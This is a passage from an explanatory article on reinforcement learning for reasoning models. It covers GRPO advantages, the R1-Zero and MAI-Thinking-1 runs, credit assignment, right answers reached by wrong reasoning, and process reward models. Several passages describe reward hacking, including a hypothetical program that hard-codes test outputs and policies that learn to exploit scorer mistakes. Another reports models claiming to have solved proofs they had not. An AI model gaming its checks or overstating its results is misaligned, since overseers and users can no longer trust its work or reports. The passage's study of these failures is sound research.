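# Why reinforcement learning for reasoning is hard: unsupervised steps, unstable training and the cost of long chains of thought

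## How reinforcement learning trains a language model to reason

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out its working before it gives an answer. This working, called the chain of thought, runs from a few hundred tokens (words or pieces of words) to more than 100,000. Models learn to write useful chains of thought largely through reinforcement learning, a family of methods in which a system makes attempts, receives a numerical reward for each result, and becomes more likely to repeat what led to high rewards. According to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the first models to use this approach successfully were OpenAI's o1, previewed in September 2024, and DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025. The rest of the industry adopted it soon afterwards.

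The method is easy to describe but hard to run. Its reward depends only on the final answer, so nothing grades the steps in between. Training runs sometimes collapse after weeks of steady progress. Generating and learning from very long outputs also takes enormous computing power, because the models have hundreds of billions of parameters.

### The training loop

Reinforcement learning starts from a model that can already write, because pre-training on a vast body of text has taught it to predict the next token. The model gives each token in its vocabulary a probability, software draws one token at random according to those probabilities, and the model runs again on the lengthened text. In reinforcement learning terms, the model is a policy, a rule that assigns a probability to each possible next move. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026)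 describes generation as the "action space", with each token counting as one action.

One pass through the loop goes as follows.

1. The policy makes several complete attempts, called rollouts, at each problem in a batch. Because the sampling is random, the attempts differ.
2. A program checks each final answer and assigns a reward.
3. The training software turns the rewards into advantages. An advantage measures how much better or worse a rollout did than expected.
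4. The software adjusts the model's weights so that tokens from the better rollouts become more probable and tokens from the worse ones less probable.

The updated policy then attempts new problems, or the same ones again. No one ever shows the model a correct solution. The loop can only strengthen what the policy already does occasionally, which helps to explain why, according to Lambert, reinforcement learning for reasoning seems to have become practical only with the leading models of about 2024 onwards, once they were good enough to sometimes reach correct answers.

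A reward that comes from such a check is called a verifiable reward. In one of Lambert's examples, the problem is to find the sum of all primes below 20. The model puts its final answer in a box, a short program extracts it, and the reward is 1 if the answer is 77 and 0 otherwise. For programming tasks, the check runs the code against a set of tests. Usually the code must pass every test, though some developers give partial credit. These checks take little computation and leave little room for dispute, but they limit which problems a developer can use. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a paper from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes a set of 26,000 mathematics questions that excludes proofs because it is difficult to check automatically whether they are correct.

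### From rewards to an update

To say that a rollout did better than expected, one needs an expectation. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek researchers introduced in 2024, takes it from the other rollouts of the same problem. If rollout *i* in a group of *G* has reward *r*, its advantage is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

where std is the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

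Suppose the policy makes 16 attempts at a hard problem and gets one right. The mean reward is 1/16, or 0.0625, and the standard deviation is about 0.242. The correct rollout therefore gets (1 − 0.0625)/0.242, which is about +3.87, and each of the 15 wrong ones gets (0 − 0.0625)/0.242, about −0.26. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) derives the general rule: with *k* correct out of *N*, a correct rollout gets √((N−k)/k) and a wrong one −√(k/(N−k)). (Software that uses the sample standard deviation, the version in the derivation in *SPPO* (2026), arrives at +3.75 and −0.25 instead.)

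The rule gives rarer outcomes advantages that are larger in size. With 15 correct out of 16, the lone failure gets −3.87 and each success gets +0.26. With eight correct, every rollout gets plus or minus 1. If all 16 succeed or all 16 fail, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero, so the model learns nothing from the problem, however much computing power the attempts used. *When Right Meets Wrong* (2026) adds that the upward and downward pushes within a group always balance, and that their size per rollout is √(p(1−p)), where *p* is the share of correct attempts. This is largest when *p* is one half, so problems that the policy solves about half the time change it most.

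The advantages then enter an objective, a quantity that the training software tries to increase. In the form that appears in Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1*, a technical report from 2026, it is

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{\sum_{i}|y_i|}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\sum_{t=1}^{|y_i|}\min\Big(\rho_{i,t}\,A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\Big)\right]$$

$$\rho_{i,t}=\frac{\pi_\theta(y_{i,t}\mid q,\,y_{i,<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_{i,t}\mid q,\,y_{i,<t})}$$

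Here *q* is the problem, *y*ᵢ is the *i*-th rollout and |*y*ᵢ| is its length in tokens. The importance ratio ρ is the probability the current policy gives a token, divided by the probability it had under the older policy that generated it. A ratio of 1 means the token's probability has not changed, and a ratio of 1.5 means the token has become 50% more likely.

The ratio is necessary because developers usually make several updates from each batch of rollouts. DeepSeek generated 8,192 rollouts at a time, split them into 16 portions and made one update on each. By the last portion, the policy had changed 15 times since it generated the rollouts. Such data is called off-policy, and the ratio corrects for the difference between the policy that generated it and the current one.

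Clipping limits the correction. Suppose ε = 0.2 and a token in a correct rollout had a probability of 0.10 when the policy generated it. The objective increases as that probability rises to 0.12 and is flat beyond that, so the token gives no further push upward. For a token in a wrong rollout with the same starting probability, the downward push stops once the probability has fallen to 0.08. Clipping removes the incentive for larger changes, but they can still happen because all tokens share the same weights, so an update for one also shifts the probabilities of others.

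Developers use different versions of the formula. DeepSeek writes the ratio for a whole response instead of a single token. Its version also subtracts a penalty for drifting away from a reference copy of the model, which the company replaced with the latest policy every 400 steps. Microsoft's version has no such penalty.

GRPO is a simplified form of an older algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO). PPO trains a second model alongside the policy, called a critic, which is usually of similar size and predicts the expected reward from a partly finished rollout. These predictions let PPO give different tokens different advantages. GRPO replaces the critic with the group's average reward, which saves memory and computation but gives every token in a rollout the same advantage.

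Some theory supports the simpler method. Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, proved that repeated rounds of GRPO with right-or-wrong rewards and a drift penalty raise the probability of success above the reference model's. But the proof assumes an idealised process that reaches the best possible policy in each round, while real runs take only small, noisy steps towards it.

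### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

The starting point for most published work is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a research model that DeepSeek released with R1 in January 2025. The company applied reinforcement learning directly to a pre-trained model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, without first training it on worked examples of reasoning. V3-Base is a mixture of experts, which means it contains many sub-networks (the experts) and sends each token through only a few of them. It uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token.

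DeepSeek used two simple rewards, one for a correct answer and one for format, which required the model to put its reasoning between two markers before answering. The prompt asked for reasoning followed by an answer and gave no advice on how to reason. DeepSeek did not use a neural network to score answers or individual steps because it feared that the policy would learn to exploit the network. Each training step used 16 rollouts for each of 32 problems, or 512 in total, and the run lasted 10,400 steps, or about 5.3 million rollouts. DeepSeek capped each rollout at 32,768 tokens before step 8,200 and at 65,536 from then on.

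Its main benchmark was the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong high-school students. Accuracy on a single attempt rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, with a visible jump when the length cap doubled. The first version of the paper reported a final accuracy of 71.0%, and both numbers are still cited. On MATH, an easier set of problems sorted into five levels, most of the gain came on the hardest level, where accuracy rose from about 55% to 90%. Accuracy on the easier levels reached its ceiling early.

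Leaked test questions alone are unlikely to account for the rise in R1-Zero's AIME score during reinforcement learning. The training text for its base model, V3-Base, runs to July 2024, after the competition, so it may have included the questions. DeepSeek removed passages that shared a run of ten words with test questions, but concedes that this cannot catch paraphrases. However, V3-Base scored 15.6% before reinforcement learning began, and R1-Zero also reached 88.1% on the 2024 Chinese national olympiad, which took place after the cutoff.

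The responses also grew longer, from hundreds of tokens to thousands, although no part of the reward was based on length. *DeepSeek-R1* tracks a list of words that suggest second thoughts, such as "mistake", "verify" and "check", and finds that their frequency rose five- to sevenfold over the run. "Wait" was almost absent early on, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became common after step 8,000. Counting words is a crude way to measure reflection, since a model can write "wait" without reconsidering anything. The growth in length is still a solid finding, and it adds considerably to the compute required.

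R1-Zero's text was often hard to read and mixed languages, mostly Chinese and English. DeepSeek trained R1, the model it meant people to use, in several further stages, beginning with a few thousand readable examples. R1 scored 79.8% on the same competition.

### MAI-Thinking-1

R1-Zero is now almost two years old, and later runs are longer and differ in many details. One of the best documented is the run that produced MAI-Thinking-1, which Microsoft released on June 2, 2026 (Microsoft AI, *Introducing MAI-Thinking-1*, 2026). Like R1-Zero, the model is a mixture of experts, with about 1 trillion parameters, of which 35 billion are active. Each expert layer has 512 experts, and each token passes through eight of them. The model scored 97.0% on AIME 2025, and Microsoft says it does not lead the field.

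It is useful here because its technical report gives the settings, the layout of the machines and a fair number of the failures. Like R1-Zero's, the run began from a model that had never seen examples of long reasoning. Microsoft AI trained three specialists separately (for science and mathematics, for programming with tools, and for helpfulness and safety) and then merged them. The table compares R1-Zero with the science and mathematics specialist, which had the longest run.

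| | DeepSeek-R1-Zero | MAI-Thinking-1, science and mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters, total and active | 671 billion, 37 billion | 962 billion, 34.7 billion |
| Rollouts per problem | 16 | 128 |
| Longest rollout | 32,768 tokens, later 65,536 | 8,000 tokens, doubling in stages to 128,000 |
| Reward | correct answer, format | correct answer, reasoning in English, a length penalty until the last stage |
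| Choice of problems | fixed set | only those that the policy solves 10% to 80% of the time |

The last row shows a practical way to handle groups with no signal. Microsoft's system first samples 16 rollouts and drops the problem if fewer than 5% or more than 80% are correct. The problem in the worked example, with one success in 16, would narrowly pass this first test. It would then need a success rate of at least 10% in the full group of 128 rollouts to count in training.

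### Where the three difficulties arise

Individual steps go unsupervised because GRPO turns the result of the check into a single advantage for every token in a rollout. If the one correct rollout in the group of 16 is 20,000 tokens long, all 20,000 get an advantage of +3.87, including those in the idea that solved the problem, a wrong turn that the model later abandoned, and a miscalculation that happened to cancel out. If a wrong rollout has an error only in its last line, all its tokens get −0.26, including those in the correct work before the error. Working out which tokens deserve the credit or the blame is the problem of credit assignment, which GRPO doesn't attempt to solve within a rollout. It relies on useful steps appearing more often in successful attempts than in failed ones, over millions of attempts.

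The instability arises in the update step. *Apriel-Reasoner* (2026) attributes part of it to noisy updates, which occur because the formula uses one reward for a whole response but an importance ratio that varies from token to token. Computing the ratio also requires the exact probability the older policy gave each token. In large runs, one program generates the rollouts and another does the training, and the two compute slightly different probabilities from the same weights. In Microsoft's early runs, these small discrepancies sometimes built up until training diverged. Restarting from a checkpoint saved before the collapse often failed, because the weights had been damaged many steps before the damage showed in the scores.

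Most of the computing power goes into generating rollouts, the first step of the loop. A model has to produce its tokens one after another, each depending on all the earlier ones, and 128 rollouts of up to 128,000 tokens can add up to more than 16 million tokens for a single problem. In Microsoft's largest run, 4,096 of the 4,864 chips only generated rollouts, and the other 768 did the training.

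Microsoft runs generation and training at the same time to keep its chips busy, but the policy then changes while long rollouts are still being written. The longest rollouts, which typically come from the hardest problems, are the most out of date when they reach the training software. Microsoft discards any rollout whose policy is more than 40 updates old. It also lowered the learning rate (the size of each update) as the limit on rollout length rose, to keep the run stable.

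## What a reward on the final answer fails to teach

A check on the final answer gives each rollout a single score, which arrives only after the last token. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) formalizes this for a response of *H* tokens by setting the reward to zero at every step before *H* and assigning the whole score to step *H*.

### One advantage for every token

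*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the GRPO update as the first expression below, leaving out clipping and the importance ratio. A rollout's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so its logarithm is the sum of their logarithms, which gives the second expression.

$$\nabla_\theta J \approx \frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} A_i\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i\mid q) = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} A_i \sum_{t=1}^{|y_i|}\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_{i,t}\mid q,\,y_{i,<t})$$

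Each term of the inner sum is the change in the weights that would make one token more likely. The advantage *A*ᵢ has no index *t*, so it multiplies every term equally, whether or not the token helped.

A reward on the final answer penalises correct steps when the rollout ends in a wrong answer. Qwen Pilot (2026), a team at Alibaba, noticed a pattern in one of its training runs that it named the "Oops Moment". The model derives a correct intermediate answer, then starts a needless re-check and ends up with a wrong one. The update makes the correct derivation less probable along with the re-check. *ConsensusBench* (Yan, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes other mismatches between the reward and the quality of the reasoning. A rollout with faultless reasoning counts as a failure if the checking rule does not recognise the answer's format, and a correct answer with no reasoning earns the full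 reward.

### Why averaging helps, and why length makes it harder

The policy can still learn from such a crude signal, because the misplaced updates partly cancel over many rollouts. Suppose a problem has two plausible methods and the policy uses each half the time. Method A leads to the right answer in 30% of attempts and method B in 10%. Overall success is 20% and the standard deviation of the reward is 0.4, so a correct rollout gets an advantage of +2 and a wrong one gets −0.5.

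So 70% of the attempts that use the better method, A, make the policy less likely to choose it. But choosing A averages 0.3 × 2 − 0.7 × 0.5 = +0.25, while choosing B averages 0.1 × 2 − 0.9 × 0.5 = −0.25, so over enough attempts the policy shifts towards A. A choice that doesn't affect success, such as between "so" and "therefore", averages zero.

But in any single rollout the push on "therefore" is as large as the push on the method. The formula roughly shows how this noise grows. A token's term is zero on average, given the text before it, so the terms of different tokens are uncorrelated and their variances add. If the terms are of similar size, the random part of the update grows with the square root of the number of tokens, while the contribution of one decisive step stays the same. In a rollout 100 times as long, the noise is about ten times as large, and the policy needs about 100 times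 as many rollouts to distinguish that step from the noise equally well. Real runs should do better, since a long chain may contain several useful steps, and a good habit such as checking a result can recur many times.

### Where the first error falls

When the final answer is wrong, the harm from penalizing every step equally depends on where the mistakes occur. If they came mostly at the end, most of the text that the update makes less likely would be correct.

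*Thinking Traps in Long Chain-of-Thought* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2026) collected 6,000 chains from four open models on 1,500 mathematics problems that at least one of the models could not solve. GLM-4.7, a language model given the reference answers, marked the earliest paragraph containing a wrong commitment, meaning a false assumption, unjustified leap or bad simplification that constrains the later reasoning. Minor arithmetic slips did not count. Two people checked 100 of the model's judgements and agreed with 93%. Of the wrong commitments, 44.4% came in the first fifth of the chain.

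Among 484 failed attempts, 89% never revised the wrong commitment, ranging from 93% for the smallest model to 80% for the largest. These figures exclude chains that recovered and reached the right answer, so they don't measure how often models fail to correct themselves. An experiment that cut chains short is more informative. When the team cut them just before the wrong commitment and let a 20-billion-parameter model continue, 17.5% of the new attempts succeeded, compared with 6.7% when the team cut them later, where the model was already re-checking its work.

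*Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* (2025) also links an incorrect first step to a 40% drop in accuracy. Some of that drop probably occurs because hard problems make both the first step and the answer more likely to be wrong. When the researchers inserted a faulty first step themselves, accuracy fell by at most 11.4%.

When a chain of thought fails because of an early error, training on the final answer also penalizes the reasoning that follows. If a 20,000-token chain goes wrong within its first fifth, at least 16,000 tokens come after the error. Many of them may be competent deductions from a false premise, but they all get the same negative advantage as the premise. A developer can't fix this by penalizing only the opening, because the position of the first error varies widely, as Xiong, Payani and Fekri (2026) found when they located it by hand in 100 chains with wrong answers for *Enhancing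 Language Model Reasoning with Structured Multi-Level Modeling*.

### Groups that carry no signal

Averaging also requires some successes to average. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) proves that with right-or-wrong rewards the whole update for one problem is

$$\frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G}\,\big(\bar{s}_+ - \bar{s}_-\big)$$

where *k* of the *G* rollouts are correct, s̄₊ is the average gradient of the correct ones and s̄₋ that of the others. GRPO learns from the contrast between the average success and the average failure, and a unanimous group (all right or all wrong) offers none.

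When each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, a group of *G* attempts is all correct or all wrong, and so gives no training signal, with probability *p*ᴳ + (1 − *p*)ᴳ. On very hard problems this is close to 1. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) describes a small model that solved 0.08% of grade-school mathematics problems. A group of eight is then entirely wrong 99.4% of the time, and a run of 6,400 groups would contain about 40 with a signal. The low success rate in this case was due to the prompt. With three worked examples added, it rose to 18.3%, and 80% of groups gave a signal.

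A problem too hard for the model has no such easy fix. Larger groups do not make the search more efficient either. At a success rate of 0.08%, about 10% of groups of 128 would contain a correct rollout, but each group takes 16 times as much compute as a group of eight, so the compute needed per informative group hardly changes.

Unanimous groups are common in ordinary runs too. *EP-GRPO* (2026) logged 16,882 training steps on the MATH problems with groups of eight, and 58.8% of the steps had no variation in reward. The share rose from 53.6% early in the run to 61.8% late, probably because the policy had learned to solve more of the problems. Such groups can still change the policy if the objective includes a penalty for drifting from a reference model. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) trained only on problems without variation in reward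 and found that this penalty dominated the update.

Even when a model occasionally solves a problem, training may not teach it to do so reliably. Chen, He and Zhao (2026), in *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models*, trained three models of 0.5 to 3 billion parameters and tracked the problems that each initially solved less than 10% of the time. Depending on the model, 23.5% to 47.2% of these problems never received a correct rollout. Another 16.7% to 30.2% received some, but the trained model still solved them less than 10% of the time. The researchers tried replaying earlier successes so that every group had one correct rollout in eight, loosening the clipping and removing the drift penalty, but none of these changes helped.

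One likely reason some problems stayed unlearned is that the models' correct answers to them came from weaker reasoning. GPT-5-mini graded the reasoning behind correct answers from 0 to 5, and its grades were much lower on these problems than on the ones the models learned to solve.

### Right answers from wrong reasoning

One of those unlearned problems asks for the volume of the region where |x+y+z| + |x+y−z| ≤ 8 and x, y and z are nonnegative. The region is a prism with a triangular base of area 8 and a height of 4, so the answer is 32. The model's chain of thought instead describes a flat square, with some corners at negative coordinates and therefore outside the region. It gives the square an area of 256 and multiplies by 1/8 without a valid reason to get 32, which earned the same reward as a proper solution.

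*Proof or Bluff?* (Petrov, Dekoninck et al., 2025) drew wide notice to the gap between answers and reasoning in March 2025. It tested leading models on the six proof problems of that year's USA Mathematical Olympiad within hours of their release. Two experts graded each problem, giving seven points for a complete proof. The leading models matched top human competitors in contests that ask only for a number, but in the paper's later version, which covers 11 models, the best scored 12.6 out of 42 on the proofs and seven models scored 2 or less. The models almost always claimed to have solved the problem.

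Some of the models' habits seemed to come from final-answer rewards. The models gave boxed answers to problems that did not ask for one, and treated patterns in a few small cases as proof. One model correctly deduced that all even numbers satisfy a problem's conditions, then boxed the number 2.

The low scores do not isolate the effect of the reward, because the models were from early 2025 and olympiad proofs are harder than numerical contests anyway. A follow-up by some of the same researchers, *The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025), comes closer. For problems with a numerical answer, they kept only solutions that got it right and had experienced competitors judge whether the proof was also right. Two judges of the same proof agreed in 90.4% of cases, which implies that a single judge errs about 5% of the time.

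Other audits track models' reasoning during training with outcome rewards. In *Beyond Correctness*, Ye, Yu and colleagues (2025) asked Claude to check solutions with correct final answers for logical or arithmetic flaws, before and after GRPO. *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (2026) uses logic problems, in which each asserted step is either valid or invalid. The table gives the rates.

| Audit | Model | Grader | Faulty reasoning among correct answers |
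|---|---|---|---|
| Ye and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, before reinforcement learning | Claude | 26.3% |
| Ye and colleagues | the same model after GRPO | Claude | 8% |
| *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* | a model trained on logic problems with outcome rewards | test of logical entailment | 10.6% (earlier steps do not establish the answer) |
| Dekoninck and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Pro | human judges | 8% |
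| Dekoninck and colleagues | o3 | human judges | almost 30% |

The rates are not directly comparable, since a single arithmetic slip counts as a flaw in one audit but does not necessarily invalidate a proof in another. Although the two audits used different samples, the drop from 26.3% to 8% suggests that outcome rewards improve reasoning to some extent. The logic audit also gave mixed results. Of about 89,000 steps in correct rollouts, 94.6% followed logically, but a rollout has about 50 steps, so on average two or three of them do not follow. A comparison model trained on correct proofs did better, with 98.2% of its steps following logically and 97.7% of its answers established by earlier steps.

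### The case that outcome rewards teach sound reasoning

Wen and colleagues offer an explanation for such improvements. Let α be the probability that a sound chain of thought ends in the right answer and β the probability that a faulty one does. Let *p* be the share of chains that are sound, and σ the standard deviation of the reward. In a large group, the average advantages are

$$\mathbb{E}[A\mid\text{sound}] = \frac{(1-p)(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma},\qquad \mathbb{E}[A\mid\text{faulty}] = -\frac{p\,(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}$$

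If α is larger than β, sound chains get a positive advantage on average and faulty ones a negative advantage, even though the reward depends only on the final answer. In the earlier example of the two methods, with sound reasoning in place of method A, α is 0.3, β is 0.1, *p* is one half, and the average advantage of sound chains is +0.25. As sound chains become more common, *p* rises. The proof requires that α exceed β, that groups be large enough to give stable averages, and that rewards vary at least somewhat.

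The argument was a reply to Yue and colleagues, who reported in 2025 that reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to succeed on one attempt, but that the base model catches up when both get many attempts. They measured this with Pass@K, the chance that at least one of *K* attempts gives the right answer. Their results suggested that the training only helps a model find solutions it could already produce.

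Wen and colleagues objected that a base model with hundreds of attempts will hit some right answers by bad reasoning. Their alternative, CoT-Pass@K, counts an attempt only if the chain of thought is correct too. From *G* sampled attempts, of which *D* have both a correct answer and a correct chain, they estimate it as

$$\text{CoT-Pass@}K = 1-\binom{G-D}{K}\Big/\binom{G}{K}$$

Pass@K uses the same formula, with the number of correct answers in place of *D*. The two metrics can differ widely. If 5 of 100 attempts give the right answer but only one of those has sound reasoning, Pass@10 is about 42% and CoT-Pass@10 is 10%.

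The researchers compared a base model, Qwen2.5-32B, with a version trained by DAPO, an open recipe built on GRPO. On the AIME contests of 2024 and 2025, the base model caught up under Pass@K, but the trained model stayed clearly ahead under CoT-Pass@K at every *K* up to 1,024. The 2025 contest is the better evidence because it took place after the cutoff of the base model's training data. The trained model's advantage was less apparent on two easier benchmarks and absent on one with many physics questions.

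An 8-billion-parameter model graded each chain several times, and the team checked some of its judgements by hand. The gap on AIME held whether a chain needed one favourable grade or all favourable grades to count as correct. But a correct chain also had to be complete, so the grader may have marked down a base model for skipping steps as well as for reasoning badly.

The team also repeated the DAPO training, which took more than two weeks on 32 chips. The share of correct answers that had correct reasoning began to rise within the first steps and kept rising, but slowly. After 180 steps, the model answered most of the easier training questions correctly nearly every time, yet a substantial fraction of those answers still had flawed reasoning.

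### When the argument fails

The advantage a sound chain receives depends on the gap between α and β, which narrows when answers are easy to guess. Suppose that half of all chains are sound and that sound ones succeed 90% of the time. If faulty chains succeed 2% of the time, as they might when the answer is a three-digit number, a sound chain gets an average advantage of +0.88. On a yes-or-no question, where faulty chains succeed half the time, it gets +0.44. *AudioRSI* (2026) raises the same problem for questions about sound recordings, where a lucky guess earns the same reward as a careful analysis.

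Weak tests can make training favour bad solutions over honest ones. If honest solutions to a programming task passed 60% of the time, because of small slips, and a program that hard-codes the expected outputs passed 90% of the time, GRPO would favour the hard-coded program. This is reward hacking, in which a policy gets a high reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure. Wen and colleagues acknowledge a related exception, in which a bias from pre-training happens to produce right answers and training may then strengthen that bias.

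Ye and colleagues express the expected reward as (1 − ε)*p* + ε, where *p* is the chance that the reasoning is valid and ε is the chance that invalid reasoning reaches the right answer. If ε is fixed, the policy can raise its reward only by reasoning validly more often, which supports Wen's position. But training can also raise ε by favouring invalid reasoning that happens to reach the right answer on the training problems.

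The gap also disappears when a model does not need its chain of thought. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model on 40 puzzle and mathematics tasks. To test whether the answer depended on the chain, they cut the chain off at successive points and measured how much the probability of the final answer still had to change. They also tested whether a second model could recover the answer from the chain without seeing the question.

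Dependence on the chain fell on 19 of the 40 tasks, and recoverability fell on 17. Both rose reliably only where accuracy improved by more than 50 percentage points. On tasks where both measures ended up low, training the model to answer without a chain worked about as well. On eight tasks with scores near zero, fine-tuning on 64 worked explanations from a stronger model raised both measures, and they kept rising during the reinforcement learning that followed.

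In *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, Bangera and Gupta (2026) tested whether reasoning mistakes could be detected from the internal activity of a 1-billion-parameter model at 13 points during training. They used probes, which are simple classifiers that take this activity as input. The model's accuracy on grade-school problems rose from 58.0% to 61.3%, but the probes became no better at distinguishing mistakes from sound steps. The accuracy gain was only 3.3 points, so the training may have been too mild to improve the probes' results. The study also doesn't show what happens inside a model like R1-Zero, whose accuracy on AIME rose by more than 60 points.

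## Scoring each step with a process reward model

The most direct way to avoid giving every step the same credit is to score each step separately. A process reward model (PRM) is a language model trained to do this, so a correct derivation can earn credit even if the answer that follows is wrong. PRMs predate reasoning models and work well for choosing among finished answers. They have been much less successful as training rewards, because the policy tends to learn to exploit the PRM's mistakes.

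### How a PRM works

A PRM needs a chain of thought in separate steps. Most software cuts the text at blank lines, though some developers ask the policy to number its steps and cut at the numbers. The PRM then estimates the probability that each step is correct, given the problem and everything before it. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) writes this as

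$$p_t=\mathrm{PRM}\big([q,\,x_{1:t-1}],\,x_t\big)$$

where *q* is the problem, *x*ₜ is step *t* and *x*₁:ₜ₋₁ is the text of the earlier steps. An outcome reward model, by contrast, gives a single probability that the final answer is correct.

Training a PRM is ordinary classification. *OpenR* (2024) puts a special marker after every step and trains the model to predict a plus or a minus sign there. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2026) instead attaches a small classifier to the language model's internal state at the end of each step. Either way, the PRM scores every step of a finished solution in one pass, which takes far less time than writing the solution did.

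A mistake makes the later steps hard to label. If step 3 is wrong and step 4 follows from it correctly, step 4 is neither clearly right nor clearly wrong. Jia and colleagues therefore label the whole text up to a given point, and count it as wrong if it contains any error. This means the labels record only where the first error occurs.

In ProcessBench, a widely used test for PRMs, a model must identify the first wrong step in a solution or state that there is none. Its F1 score is the harmonic mean of its accuracy on flawed solutions and its accuracy on error-free ones, so a model that approves everything scores zero.

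### Ranking finished answers

In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022), Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind compared feedback on final answers (outcome feedback) with feedback on each step (process feedback) on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems. Outcome feedback alone led to about as few wrong answers as process feedback and needed fewer labels. To get sound reasoning as well, they needed process feedback or a learned scorer that imitated it. Their best results cut the rate of wrong answers from the previous best of 16.8% to 12.7%. Among solutions with the right answer, the share with faulty reasoning fell from 14.0% to 3.4%. They recommended outcome feedback where a reliable and complete check exists, and process feedback elsewhere.

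Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI used the harder MATH problems in *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023). They had people rate the steps of about 75,000 model-written solutions and released the 800,000 labels as PRM800K, which researchers still use. To test their PRM, they sampled 1,860 solutions to each of 500 problems and picked the one whose step probabilities had the highest product. The chosen solution was correct for 78.2% of the problems, compared with 72.4% for an outcome reward model and 69.6% for a majority vote.

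In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern with a 7-billion-parameter PRM they trained on PRM800K. The model that wrote the answers solved 42.4% of MATH problems in one attempt. With 1,024 attempts per problem, taking the majority answer solved 57.4%, and letting the PRM choose the answer solved 62.6%.

In these two tests, the PRM only ranked finished answers, and the model that wrote them did not change. The PRM's errors matter much more in training, because thousands of updates push the policy towards whatever the PRM scores highly, including text it overrates. A flaw that rarely affects a ranking can then come to dominate the policy's output.

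### Where the labels come from

Human annotators give the most reliable labels. *AutoPRM* (2024) describes a typical procedure, in which annotators compare a model's solution with a reference and mark the first significant error. A step is a significant error if it is wrong or if it puts the correct answer out of reach unless the model revises it. The steps before it count as correct and the rest as incorrect. This is expensive even for short solutions, and competition problems need annotators who could solve them. A chain of 20,000 tokens is roughly 15,000 English words, which would take about an hour just to read.

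Sampling can label steps without annotators. A model completes the solution several times from the end of a given step, and the step's score is the fraction of completions that reach the right answer. If six of eight do, the step scores 0.75. Math-Shepherd, a dataset from 2024, made this method popular. *MM-PRM* (2025) describes tree search, which branches from many partial solutions, as the most effective way to produce such labels in bulk.

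A success rate measures how likely the model is to reach the right answer after a step, not whether the step is correct. A model may recover from a wrong step, or fail after a correct one because the rest of the problem is hard. *Cliff Tokens* (Ko, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from AIME 2025. The chance of success fell sharply at two tokens, from 0.69 to 0.34 and later from 0.44 to 0.16, but neither token was the arithmetic error. The chance rose to 0.80 after the model wrote "But wait" and corrected itself. Of 358 chains with at least one such drop, 32.4% still ended in the right answer.

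The drops are still informative. When the team cut Llama-3.1-8B's failed chains just before the first drop and let the model continue, 60% of the new attempts at grade-school problems succeeded, compared with 23% when they cut just after it.

In a third approach, a language model writes a critique of the solution before it judges each step. Some developers prompt a strong model to do this, and others train a model for the task. *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) reports that the 2024 ProcessBench paper found that existing PRMs usually failed to generalize to problems harder than those in GSM8K and MATH, and did worse than prompted models that wrote critiques.

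The table gives more recent ProcessBench scores from *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Cong and colleagues, 2026). The average covers four sets of problems, of which GSM8K is the easiest and Omni-MATH is among the hardest.

| Scorer | Source of step labels | GSM8K | Omni-MATH | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on PRM800K | people | 68.2 | 44.3 | 56.5 |
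| Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on Math-Shepherd | sampled continuations | 62.5 | 7.7 | 28.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | sampled continuations and a stronger model | 87.3 | 71.1 | 78.3 |
| GenPRM-32B, which writes critiques | sampled continuations and a stronger model | 83.1 | 72.8 | 77.6 |
| GPT-5.4-Instruct, prompted for critiques | none | 89.8 | 69.1 | 79.4 |
| o1-mini, prompted for critiques | none | 93.2 | 82.4 | 87.9 |

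The first two rows come closest to a controlled comparison, since both scorers started from the same 7-billion-parameter model. The scorer with human labels averaged nearly twice the score of the one with sampled labels, and the latter almost never succeeded on Omni-MATH. The datasets also differ in size and in the solutions they contain, so the gap does not come from label quality alone. The other rows also differ in model size and age, but they show that a good general model can check steps without step labels.

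*Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models* (2026) uses symbolic checking to build faulty chains whose first error is in a known place, instead of judging existing solutions.

### The cost of sampled continuations

Sampling becomes very expensive as chains get longer, for two reasons. A longer chain has more points to test, and the continuation from each point is also longer. If a chain has *T* tokens and software samples *N* continuations after every token, Ko and colleagues calculate the total as

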